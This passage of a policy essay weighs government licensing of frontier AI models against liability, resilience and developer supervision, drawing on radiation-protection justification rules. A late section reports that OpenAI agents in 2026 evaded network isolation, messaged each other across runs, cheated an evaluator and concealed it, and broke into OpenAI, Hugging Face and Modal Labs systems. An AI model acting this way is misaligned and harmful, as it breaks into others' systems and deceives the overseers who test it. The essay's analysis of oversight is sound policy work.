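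Lyons adds that an FDA for AI could not assess risks the way the FDA does for drugs. Trials can measure a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, but a model's behaviour emerges from billions of parameters and an almost unlimited range of inputs, and nobody can estimate the probability of a failure they haven't imagined. Developers have full access to their models and still cannot stop them from producing fabricated information. A government certificate would therefore give people "a false sense of security".

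The second argument weakens the first, because if nobody can predict how a model will fail, the developer's better knowledge is not enough to show that releasing it is safe. Lyons gives a good reason for officials not to promise safety, but an official could refuse consent because nobody can rule out a disaster.

A lack of money and access also explains part of the government's ignorance. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* warns that there is no real enforcement if the only experts able to audit AI systems work for the companies. But CAISI already has voluntary agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Castro wants Congress to give it more money for this work, which would supply some of the knowledge officials now lack. In radiation protection, the operator also knows more than the regulator, and ICRP would have the operator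 convince the regulator.

### Benefits that nobody can list in advance

People discover many of a general-purpose model's uses only after its release. An official who blocks a model also prevents uses that nobody has thought of yet, so nobody will complain about losing them. David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, cites the internet as the precedent. "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet," he wrote in July, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), adding that the country could win at AI the same way while dealing with risks "in a targeted way".

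The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose president is Daniel Castro, made a similar argument against the ban that Sanders and Casar proposed. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026) lists faster medical and scientific research, higher productivity and lower costs for families as benefits of advanced AI. It calls the benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks "speculative".

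However, the tangible benefits come from models that already exist. Both the benefits and the risks of the next model are predictions, and ITIF itself writes only that more capable systems "could" bring medical breakthroughs. ITIF's complaint is stronger when applied to this bill, because the bill's list of forbidden "precursor" traits seems to cover models that people already use.

Uncertainty about benefits is a good argument against a detailed state decision, because a regulator that asked for a list of future uses and their values would get guesswork. But the developer cannot write that list either. Its board approves a training run as a bet on revenue, which leaves out harm to strangers and any benefit the company cannot charge for. A legislature could make a broader judgement without a list, for example that society should accept more capable models until they reach some specified danger.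 Emma Reynolds found the Rolls-Royce reactor justified before anyone could state its final radiation doses, although she could rely on a long record of similar reactors.

When mistakes are small and reversible, uncertainty about benefits is a reason against requiring any kind of government consent, because letting people try things is the easiest way to learn how useful they are. This was true of most websites, and it is true of most uses of AI. A model that might help someone start a pandemic is different, because people could discover the mistake only by suffering its consequences.

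### Delay, start-ups and political favour

Castro notes that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while developers often produce a new model within months. Sacks said in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Castro adds that foreign developers will keep publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so criminals could get similar capabilities elsewhere.

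A review as slow as the FAA's would end a lead of nine months, but lawmakers can set deadlines. A 45-day hold, like the provisional order in the FRONTIER Act, would use up between a sixth and a quarter of the lead that Sacks describes. The loss would be smaller if the hold covered only release, because the company could keep training its next model. Requiring a licence to train would use up more of the lead.

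The cost of compliance might also protect the largest companies. Lyons expects Anthropic and OpenAI to absorb it much more easily than a start-up could, and was not surprised that Altman asked for licensing in 2023. Lyons quotes the economist Harold Demsetz, who wrote of utilities that "regulation has often been sought because of the inconvenience of competition". A licence could also push companies to make their products more alike, which would leave them fewer ways to compete.

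Sacks made a related complaint in October, writing that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. Any fixed threshold could plausibly have this effect, because computation gets cheaper and more start-ups can afford to cross it. Supporters of licensing worry instead that better algorithms will let developers train dangerous models with less computation than the threshold. Both could happen with the same threshold, so someone would have to keep revising it.

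Amodei answered the charge of self-interest in August. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as a gift to established companies, that people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power, and that both views are too simple. He added that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies. Anthropic's June framework exempts most start-ups because it applies only to developers with very large revenue or research spending. A start-up that exceeded those thresholds would face the full cost of complying, but it would already be spending so much on chips that the paperwork would probably not be its main obstacle.

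The political objection is harder to answer. Castro argues that once a company needs permission, technical decisions "inevitably become political ones", and developers start competing for the regulator's favour. Castro thinks Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War in early 2026 would have gone very differently if the government could have held up all the company's commercial releases. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, likewise expects an FDA-style regulator for AI to punish companies that are out of favour, particularly since people use AI to express themselves.

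Castro compares models to books, where American law mostly punishes fraud or defamation after publication instead of requiring review in advance. Former national security officials do have to submit their books for review, and even this narrow rule has led to years of disputes. But the comparison may not persuade a court. Mark and Scher think a carefully written licensing scheme would probably survive a First Amendment challenge.

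The government can already put pressure on a developer without an approval law, as it did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic. A statute with published standards and quick appeals might leave officials less room for favouritism than their existing powers do. But Castro's fear would still apply, because the statute would also give officials a new reason to deal with every developer before every release.

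### Lawsuits in place of a gatekeeper

Lyons would rely on the courts. Lawsuits would show which capabilities and design choices cause real injuries, and practitioners would gradually turn the results into industry standards. Lyons admits that this is slower and messier than licensing, but expects it to adapt better as the technology changes.

Holding large AI companies liable for their models has support across party lines. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wrote in September that these companies should bear product liability and could face civil or even criminal cases if they released unsafe technology. Sacks agreed, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Bloomberg.

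Liability does not require officials to know anything in advance. The company chooses its own precautions and pays if they turn out to be inadequate. This works well for harms the company can afford, at least if victims can win their cases. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million, and so is the company's expected loss in court, so it has reason to spend up to $10 million to remove the danger.

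If the damage exceeds a company's assets, the company doesn't bear all of it. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $200 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion.

| Value of the company | Possible damage | Expected harm at a 1% chance | Most the company can expect to lose | Share of the harm it bears |
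|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $20 trillion | $200 billion | $10 billion | 5% |
| $1 billion | $20 trillion | $200 billion | $10 million | 0.005% |

Now suppose that six more months of safety work would remove the danger of the $20 trillion disaster and cost the company $50 billion. The work would prevent four times as much expected harm as it cost. But it would reduce the company's expected liability by only $10 billion, so the company would be $40 billion better off skipping it. The directors could believe all these figures and still release the model without doing the work, and no court could make the company pay the remaining $19 trillion after a disaster.

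A start-up has even less to lose, as the last row shows. Liability is therefore weakest for the small companies that Lyons and Sacks want to protect from the cost of licensing.

Kolt (2024), in a law review article, also concludes that developers are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, accepts the criticism that licensing by compute threshold is brittle and top-down, but its *Preparing for Launch* concedes that, in the worst case, the risks to the public could far exceed a company's incentive to prevent misuse.

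Several changes to the law would narrow the gap. Compulsory insurance would add the insurers' money to the company's, but no insurer could pay $20 trillion. Prison terms do not depend on a company's assets, although prosecutors would usually have to prove that someone was at least reckless. Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the catastrophe the company risked. That could make a large difference, but only if a smaller accident came first.

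According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), EU law will treat stand-alone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. Victims will not have to prove negligence, which removes one of Salvador's objections to relying on lawsuits. However, the company's assets will still limit how much victims can recover, and the EU will apply the new rules alongside the AI Act, not in place of it.

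Approval also does not have to replace liability. In the United States, federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many lawsuits against its maker, but approval of a brand-name drug usually does not. Congress could apply the rule for drugs to AI.

### Sacks's answer to the call for a slowdown

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to exempt developers from antitrust law so that they could discuss how to slow down together. Sacks replied within a day. He wrote that the companies were the frontier and that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them "to agree not to build it". According to Constantin, Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would supersede product liability.

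In interviews on 14 September, Sacks called product safety a basic duty that AI companies should not use as a bargaining chip. He also suggested that fears of AI were overblown, saying in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." But he was open to some regulation. 凤凰网 reports that he favoured transparency and auditing standards, as long as the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies.

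On this view, developers already decide whether to build a model and are trying to hand that decision to someone else. American law does largely leave the decision to them. No statute obliges a company to train a more capable model, and a board can refuse to train one it thinks too dangerous. A chief executive who warns of catastrophe but approves the next training run cannot blame that choice entirely on the lack of a regulator.

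But each company can stop work only on its own models, and its rivals can carry on without it. It would help more if the leading companies stopped together, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back a product. The companies' lawyers could not be sure that a court would accept safety as a reason. Sacks leaves developers free to stop alone, which may achieve little, but opposes the antitrust waiver that would reduce the legal risk of stopping together.

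The reply is also hard to reconcile with the warning in June that every month counts. If a few months could lose the race with China, a voluntary slowdown would be as damaging as a compulsory one. Sacks could answer that the remaining American companies would keep the lead if one dropped out, but then the slowdown would not delay frontier development.

Sacks describes OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly. If he is right, then for some time the existence of superintelligence could depend on whether the two companies' boards reach an agreement. By objecting to a cartel, Sacks accepts that the public has an interest in what these companies decide together. His alternative gives the public a say in that decision only through lawsuits, after the harm has occurred.

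### Preparing society instead of controlling models

Some researchers reach a similar view of licensing without trusting developers or playing down AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a non-profit to study how society can adapt to advanced AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how quickly people and organisations change will determine the pace of AI's effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials unless someone reforms the trials. They want institutional reform and a wide range of defences, and write that resilience, the most neglected of these, "must become central". They observe that some of the industry's fiercest critics share its belief that capabilities decide everything, and so concentrate on slowing their growth.

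The four theses that sum up this position do not mention licensing, but Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped write them, had addressed it directly in May in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue against "extraordinary" government intervention, which they identify by three features: it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, it burdens people other than those who do the harm, and it bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features a measure has, they argue, the stronger its justification must be. A requirement to get a licence before training a model would have the first two. It would often have the third if a president imposed it by decree, but not if Congress enacted it.

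Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection to government control is practical. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no comparable bottleneck in AI, where rivals can match the frontier within months and many companies publish their models' weights. To keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, a government would need lasting authority to license releases and would have to restrict open-weight models. They ask supporters of such controls to say how far they would go, for instance whether they would restrict researchers from moving between countries.

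Belfield, by contrast, regards advanced chips as such a bottleneck. Both views may be right at different times. Control over chips can limit who trains the first model with a given capability, but does little once that model's weights are public or a cheaper method exists. A licence would then provide time rather than permanent safety, and its value would depend on how people used that time.

Kapoor and Narayanan want to make society harder to attack. For decades programmers have had automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human can match. Governments left these tools freely available, and defenders came to use them routinely. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids, including payments to people who report flaws. They would also guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials,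 which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

They support transparency and audits, and think that modest evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. None of these measures requires a developer to get anyone's consent to build a model, so the decision stays with the developer.

Their approach has a timing problem, which they partly acknowledge. Hospitals adopt new defences slowly, whereas an attacker, as they point out, does not have to wait for an organisation to change. They also concede that the US government is poor at the patient, coordinated work that resilience needs. That weakness would affect a licensing agency too, although one agency watching a handful of companies has a simpler job than thousands of hospitals and schools.

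Another difficulty with resilience is who pays for it. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But unless governments tax developers to fund it, taxpayers, hospitals and schools will have to pay, and many of them had no part in the decision to build the model. Supporters of a licence object that developers impose risks on strangers, and this approach would also make those strangers pay for protection.

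## Whether to decide on a class of models, on each model or on the developer

A government that wants a say in which frontier models are built can decide once about a whole class of models, decide on each model separately, or supervise developers without ruling on particular models. A decision about a class can be slow and public because it is rare, but it only works if people can tell which models belong to the class.

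### How radiation authorities draw a class

The UK government applies justification "generically rather than at the level of individual uses". A factory can X-ray its welds without first asking a minister because industrial radiography is already an accepted class, although regulators still control how it does so. Anyone can rely on a decision about a class. For that reason, a trade body, the Nuclear Industry Association, often applies on behalf of reactor designers, according to World Nuclear News' *UK justification decision sought for Rolls-Royce SMR*.

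A class can be broad or narrow, but its members should have roughly similar benefits and harms. Nuclear power as a whole is usually too broad a class because reactor designs can differ substantially, though ministers may judge several similar designs together. The class that Emma Reynolds approved in 2026, like the earlier one for the EPR, covers a single named design, according to Burges Salmon's *Rolls-Royce SMR receives positive justification decision*. The environment department's *Consultation on the Nuclear Industry Association's Application for Regulatory Justification* (2025) had asked whether the design was a new class or part of an existing one, and whether the proposed class was suitably defined. An engineer can answer such questions from a blueprint, before anyone builds the reactor.

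### Three levels of decision in medicine

Medicine needs finer decisions, because a scan that helps one patient may expose another to radiation for nothing. Since 1996 ICRP has separated three levels of justification:

- Radiation in medicine generally: ICRP now takes it for granted that this does more good than harm.
- A defined procedure, such as a chest X-ray for people with certain symptoms: professional bodies judge, together with health and radiation authorities, whether it usually improves diagnosis or treatment.
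- An individual patient: the doctor judges whether the procedure will do this person more good than harm.

Article 19 of the EU's radiation directive also requires member states to justify medical exposures both as a class and individually, whereas they need to justify exposures of workers and the public only as a class.

The state leaves the decision about a patient to a professional. The doctor knows the patient's history, and the patient bears the risk, gets the benefit and can refuse. In the UK, a clinician may use a procedure outside every approved class if the patient needs it. In a draft on radiological protection in medicine, ICRP (2007) observed that governments rarely stop ineffective or dangerous procedures, and that practitioners usually abandon them after bad experiences, new information or lawsuits. But ICRP also warned that hospitals that earn money from scans may order too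 many.

Under a similar division for AI, the state would approve classes of models and the developer would decide on each model, as the doctor does for each patient. Developers know their models well, but most of the people a model endangers are not the developer's customers and, unlike patients, cannot refuse the risk. The developer also earns money from each release, as a hospital does from scans. A single frontier model can have hundreds of millions of users, so approving one is more like approving a procedure than treating a patient.

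Frontier models are also few enough for officials to examine each one. Belfield notes that the companies capable of frontier training runs each carry out only one or two a year. With five to ten such companies, an agency would face between 5 and 20 decisions a year. Specialists could manage that many, but it is a lot for a minister and a parliament. By comparison, World Nuclear News lists only five reactor designs for which the British association has sought justification. If elected politicians are to judge whether the benefits of AI outweigh its dangers, they will probably have to judge classes of models rather than each model.

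### Computation as the boundary

Existing laws mostly define the class by training computation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned, states that most AI-specific thresholds already did so in January 2025. A developer can work out the figure before training, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests for dangerous capabilities can miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of, whereas a computation threshold applies whether or not anyone has foreseen the danger.

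As Belfield warns, better algorithms weaken such a threshold, perhaps quickly. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Developers can also get more capability from less training computation in other ways. They can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). They can also let a finished model work on each question for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold rules it compares attaches a duty to this later computation.

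An early example is OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1's release. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), who note this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think it unlikely that o3-mini's training reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training computation is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation used to produce artificial training data, and whether it should count computation twice when a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint. If a model keeps learning while people use it, its training never ends. And if a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, lawmakers must decide whether the law also covers a small model built to that design. Each question has several reasonable answers, so two states with the same threshold could cover different models,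 and a developer could choose whichever counting method kept its model just below the threshold.

The threshold is still useful as a first screen for models that may be highly capable, which is how *Beyond Training* treats it. But a screen only identifies models that deserve a closer look. A justification decision has to describe the benefits and harms society is accepting, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations doesn't measure either.

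### Capability or risk as the boundary

A capability definition describes the danger directly. A legislature could, for example, prohibit any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks to decide when they need stronger safeguards, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes.

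Lawmakers can write such a definition years ahead, but nobody can be sure that a model fits it until the model exists. Unlike a reactor's blueprint, an AI developer's plans do not settle the question in advance. Forecasts and tests at checkpoints, as in Salvador's licensing scheme, reduce the uncertainty but do not remove it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also argue that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring it under regulation.

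The third possibility is to define the class by risk, as the FRONTIER Act does when it lets an official suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A definition by risk takes account of safeguards, so a capable model with strong protections may pass while a weaker one without them fails. The same model can also become less risky as hospitals and power companies improve their defences. In medicine, ICRP's 2007 draft similarly allows that a country with few resources may justify chest fluoroscopy, a continuous X-ray view, where a richer country would choose an ordinary X-ray.

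However, defining a class of models by risk requires evaluations that experts accept. Two competent evaluators may give very different estimates of the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, and each could defend their estimate. Such a definition also saves officials little work, because they must still judge whether each model is unacceptably risky, which the decision about the class was supposed to settle.

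The main laws and bills combine these approaches, and several add a test of the company's size.

| Law or bill | What brings a model or developer within it | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of "systemic risk"; the Commission can also designate models | Compute, then risk |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Compute and company |
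| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million in computing costs | Compute and cost |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Pause: 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Ban: superintelligence or a "precursor" trait | Compute; capability |
| FRONTIER Act | Suspension: imminent catastrophic risk. Audit: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Risk; company |
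| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, and either AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Compute and company |

The compute thresholds differ partly because the rules have different purposes. A duty to publish documents can have a high threshold without much harm, but a pause fails altogether if its threshold is too high.

### Regulating the company

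Ball, a policy analyst, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would base regulation mostly on the developer rather than on a definition of the model. They propose regulating any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and lawmakers could instead count only spending on computation. The duties would cover everything the company does that bears on the risk.

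Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, and they give American finance as a precedent. Regulators supervise banks largely as institutions, because banks change their products constantly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. They approve drugs one at a time, because drug development is slow and a drug does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The list of leading AI developers also changes more slowly than the list of leading models, and legislators without technical training can follow it more easily.

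Some dangers also lie outside any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer could have a highly capable agent without sensitive knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with it, and the two could be dangerous together even if each passed its own tests. Supervising the company also avoids having to define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers keep updating and combining old ones. The company would report at regular intervals on any major capability it had found in its systems, and would disclose major decisions between reports.

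Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two weaknesses. The first is that a developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. The second, more serious weakness is that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, many small developers could cause a disaster while spending far less than $1 billion. They admit that they have no very good answer to this. They suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure, but say that regulating the leading companies would still be necessary.

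Their definition also depends partly on capability, because the spending counts only if its aim or foreseeable result is a model that can reason and adapt about as well as a typical person. But an official can assess a company's aims and budget before training begins, when it is impossible to assess the finished model's abilities.

Regulating the developer determines who is supervised, but not which kinds of model may be built. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that the duties could range from disclosure to something as strict as nuclear licensing. In the terms used in radiation protection, even the strictest version would be authorisation, because a well-run company could still build a kind of model that nobody had judged worth its risks.

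### The same ability for a tenth of the computation

Suppose a government approves models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP after weighing their benefits against the help they might give to attackers. Its conditions on security and testing apply from 10²⁶ FLOP upwards. Later, a start-up trains an equally capable model with 10²⁵ FLOP. At the rates cited in *The Closing Window*, this could happen after about 25 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, or after about seven months if it improves sixtyfold.

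The start-up's model falls below the compute threshold, so it is outside the approved class, and its treatment depends on the rule for models outside that class. American state laws don't cover smaller models, so under a rule like theirs the start-up could ignore the conditions. British radiation law forbids any new class until a minister has approved it, and a similar rule for AI would block the start-up's model even though it is no more capable than those already on the market. The government could lower the threshold to 10²⁵, but the class would then also include older models that used as much computation and are much less capable.

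Large developers can use the better method too. If one of them applies it to a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the resulting model may be as capable as one that would once have needed 10²⁷. It would still belong to the approved class, although the government never considered a model that capable. This is arguably worse than missing the start-up, because the developer could claim official approval for the model.

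A capability definition puts the start-up's model in the right class and would show that the larger model had become too capable for that class. But someone has to test both models, and a start-up below every compute threshold might have no duty to test anything. It might already have stored its model on poorly protected servers before finding out what the model could do.

A definition based on risk could treat the start-up's model differently from the original, even though the two have the same ability. Cheaper training lets more people build such a model, and a small company's model may be easier to steal, but defenders have had time to prepare. The evaluators would have to assess the risk again, and might reasonably disagree.

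Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger does not cover the start-up if it spends $200 million a year. A company with a budget of several billion dollars that trained the same small model would be under supervision, however little computation it used.

A combination would work better than any of these alone. Officials could use a low compute threshold to decide which training runs to watch, then use tests to determine whether a model belonged to the approved class. British law has a procedure for this kind of classification. The Secretary of State determines whether a practice is new or belongs to an existing class, without having to justify the whole class again.

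### When the evidence changes

A class decision also needs a way to be reopened. Anyone in the UK may ask for a review when there is new and important evidence about a practice's effectiveness or consequences, and ministers may start one themselves. Evidence counts as important if it may significantly change the balance of benefits and harms. A tenfold fall in the cost of a dangerous model would surely qualify, because it would let many more people build one.

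Radioactive lightning rods show what can happen without such a decision. An annex to the IAEA's *GSG 5*, a guide to justification, describes the case. From the 1930s, builders in many countries installed rods containing radioactive material because they believed it widened the area a rod protected. Engineers doubted this by the 1960s, and it is now widely accepted that the material does nothing. Many countries have run programmes to remove the rods since 1970, but many rods are still on buildings, which may be poorly protected as a result. The annex found no published justification decision for them. Nobody had to state the expected benefit at the outset, so critics had no official finding to challenge.

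Many uses of radiation were already widespread when ICRP formulated its principle of justification, and authorities generally treated them as implicitly justified. Companies have similarly put frontier models into wide use without any government deciding that they do more good than harm. An AI law could treat models already in use as implicitly justified too, but it would then need a procedure for reviewing them.

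The IAEA advises regulators to consider the costs and risks of reversing an old decision, including the effect on people who already own the product. For AI, the effect of a reversal depends largely on how the developer released the model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though its customers may suffer. If the company has published the weights, a review of the decision would mostly affect later models.

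Under the British procedure, anyone who wants a review must also first produce enough evidence to show that one is needed. That suits reactors, which change slowly. If efficiency can improve tenfold in seven months, an approval for AI could be out of date before critics had gathered that evidence. A legislature could give each approval an expiry date instead, so that developers would have to show that the original reasons still held.

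## At which stage the decision should be made

An expiry date determines when officials must reconsider an approval, but not when they should first give it. Officials decide whether to approve a reactor before construction, because they can learn most of what they need from the blueprint. A frontier model takes shape gradually during training, and someone could stop it at four points: before training starts, at a checkpoint, before the company's staff begin to use it, and before release.

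The choice changes as a project proceeds. Suppose the company planning a training run has budgeted $300 million for the model, and has spent $30 million of that on data and small trial runs by the day it is ready to start the run.

### Before training

A refusal at this stage prevents every harm the model could do, because there is no model yet to steal or misuse. A government could have the power to refuse, because it can control access to chips. Stopping also costs the least at this stage, although $30 million understates what a large developer has at stake. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. If refused, a company with commitments like these could use the spare chips to serve existing customers, but its investors are betting on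 rapid progress.

If the decision came before training, officials would have to judge a model that does not yet exist. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, developers can forecast the overall loss before training, but individual abilities can appear abruptly and break the trend.

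*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined existing data on whether small models' losses predict how well larger models will do particular tasks. The results closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

Forecasts for the whole industry may be more reliable. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six forecasting methods on the results of 38 existing models. They then predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in a well-known test of software repair, and made similar forecasts for cybersecurity and AI research. They warned that these forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for recent gains from letting models work longer on each question.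 Because the forecasts were based on models' release dates, they can help a legislature decide when it will need a law, but they are of little use to an official judging whether a particular company's model will be more dangerous than its rivals'.

Test scores also don't measure harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using a weighted sum of a model's scores on public tests to predict how much the model would help someone do harm, with the weights taken from studies of older models. The proposal is a first step, and it would work badly for a new kind of danger that those studies had not measured.

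In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described how far such forecasts reach. OpenAI measures loss on private computer code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

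Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. "I don't know what those capabilities will be," he wrote, adding that OpenAI may not be testing for them today (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). An official reading the company's application might therefore learn fairly precisely when the model would gain new abilities, but not what they would be. That could be reason enough to refuse a whole class of models, but it is a poor basis for distinguishing between two similar ones.

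### At a checkpoint

A third of the way through training, the company has spent $120 million and has a partly trained model that testers can examine. Their measurements improve forecasts of what the model will be able to do later. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a system that predicts a model's later accuracy from its progress so far. Its average error across 66 tasks was about 2%, compared with 3.6% for an older method. However, the researchers used open models, and accuracy on such tasks is easier to score than the ability to help build a weapon.

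*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that its method predicted when an ability would appear in small experiments, but does not claim that the method works on frontier models. Researchers do not know of early signs for most of the abilities that worry them. A frontier developer also trains each model only once, so it has no otherwise identical run in which the ability failed to appear, and cannot easily measure how often the method would raise a false alarm.

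A checkpoint can also mislead if it comes too early. After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for results that score well. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published figures showing how much this training can change a model. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, The Rupture Brief reports. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also notes that models trained with similar amounts of computation can differ widely after this later training.

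Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models better. Kaplan's figures are a reason not to define those limits by loss alone. Kaplan warned that a cap on pre-training alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, possibly "a more dangerous path". Pachocki allowed for other measurements alongside perplexity. But each company tests on its own code, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments than OpenAI's, so the same figure per fragment means different things at the two companies. A regulator would need its own tests and at least one checkpoint after reinforcement learning had begun.

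The company's engineers can stop the training run fastest, since they see the results first. An outsider could also stop it if the engineers had to share the results and wait for an answer. The company can easily undo a stop at this stage by resuming from its saved copy of the model. But thieves can already steal that copy, and the events of 2026 showed that a model can do harm while its developer is still training and testing it.

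### The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around restrictions on their network access. Agents in different runs sent each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the runs. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to conceal the cheating, and broke into some systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, all without a person guiding each step. This account comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts were appointed by the UN General Assembly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the agents were trying to raise their scores on a test and that they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs.

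The known damage was limited. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached several credentials and some internal datasets, but that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models. Hugging Face was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data.

Experts disagree about what went wrong. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio says that three conditions for losing control came together that summer: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel accepts that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity, but worries more that the way developers now train agents may give them unintended goals and lead them to hide what they do. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment.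 We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reply that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects the established remedy of holding companies liable.

The disagreement affects the choice of remedy much more than the choice of stage. Approval at release would have come too late whether OpenAI's training methods or its security failed. A decision before training could have helped if it had required containment, which an inspector can check without knowing what the model will be able to do. Requiring tests at checkpoints would not have been enough by itself, because some of these agents broke out during tests. Tests for dangerous abilities give a model the chance to use them, so a law that requires such tests should also require secure places to run them.

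The incident also shows that people can be slow to understand what a model is doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Companies with full access to their own records can miss such things for weeks, so an official who reads a summary every few months will probably do no better.

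### Before internal use

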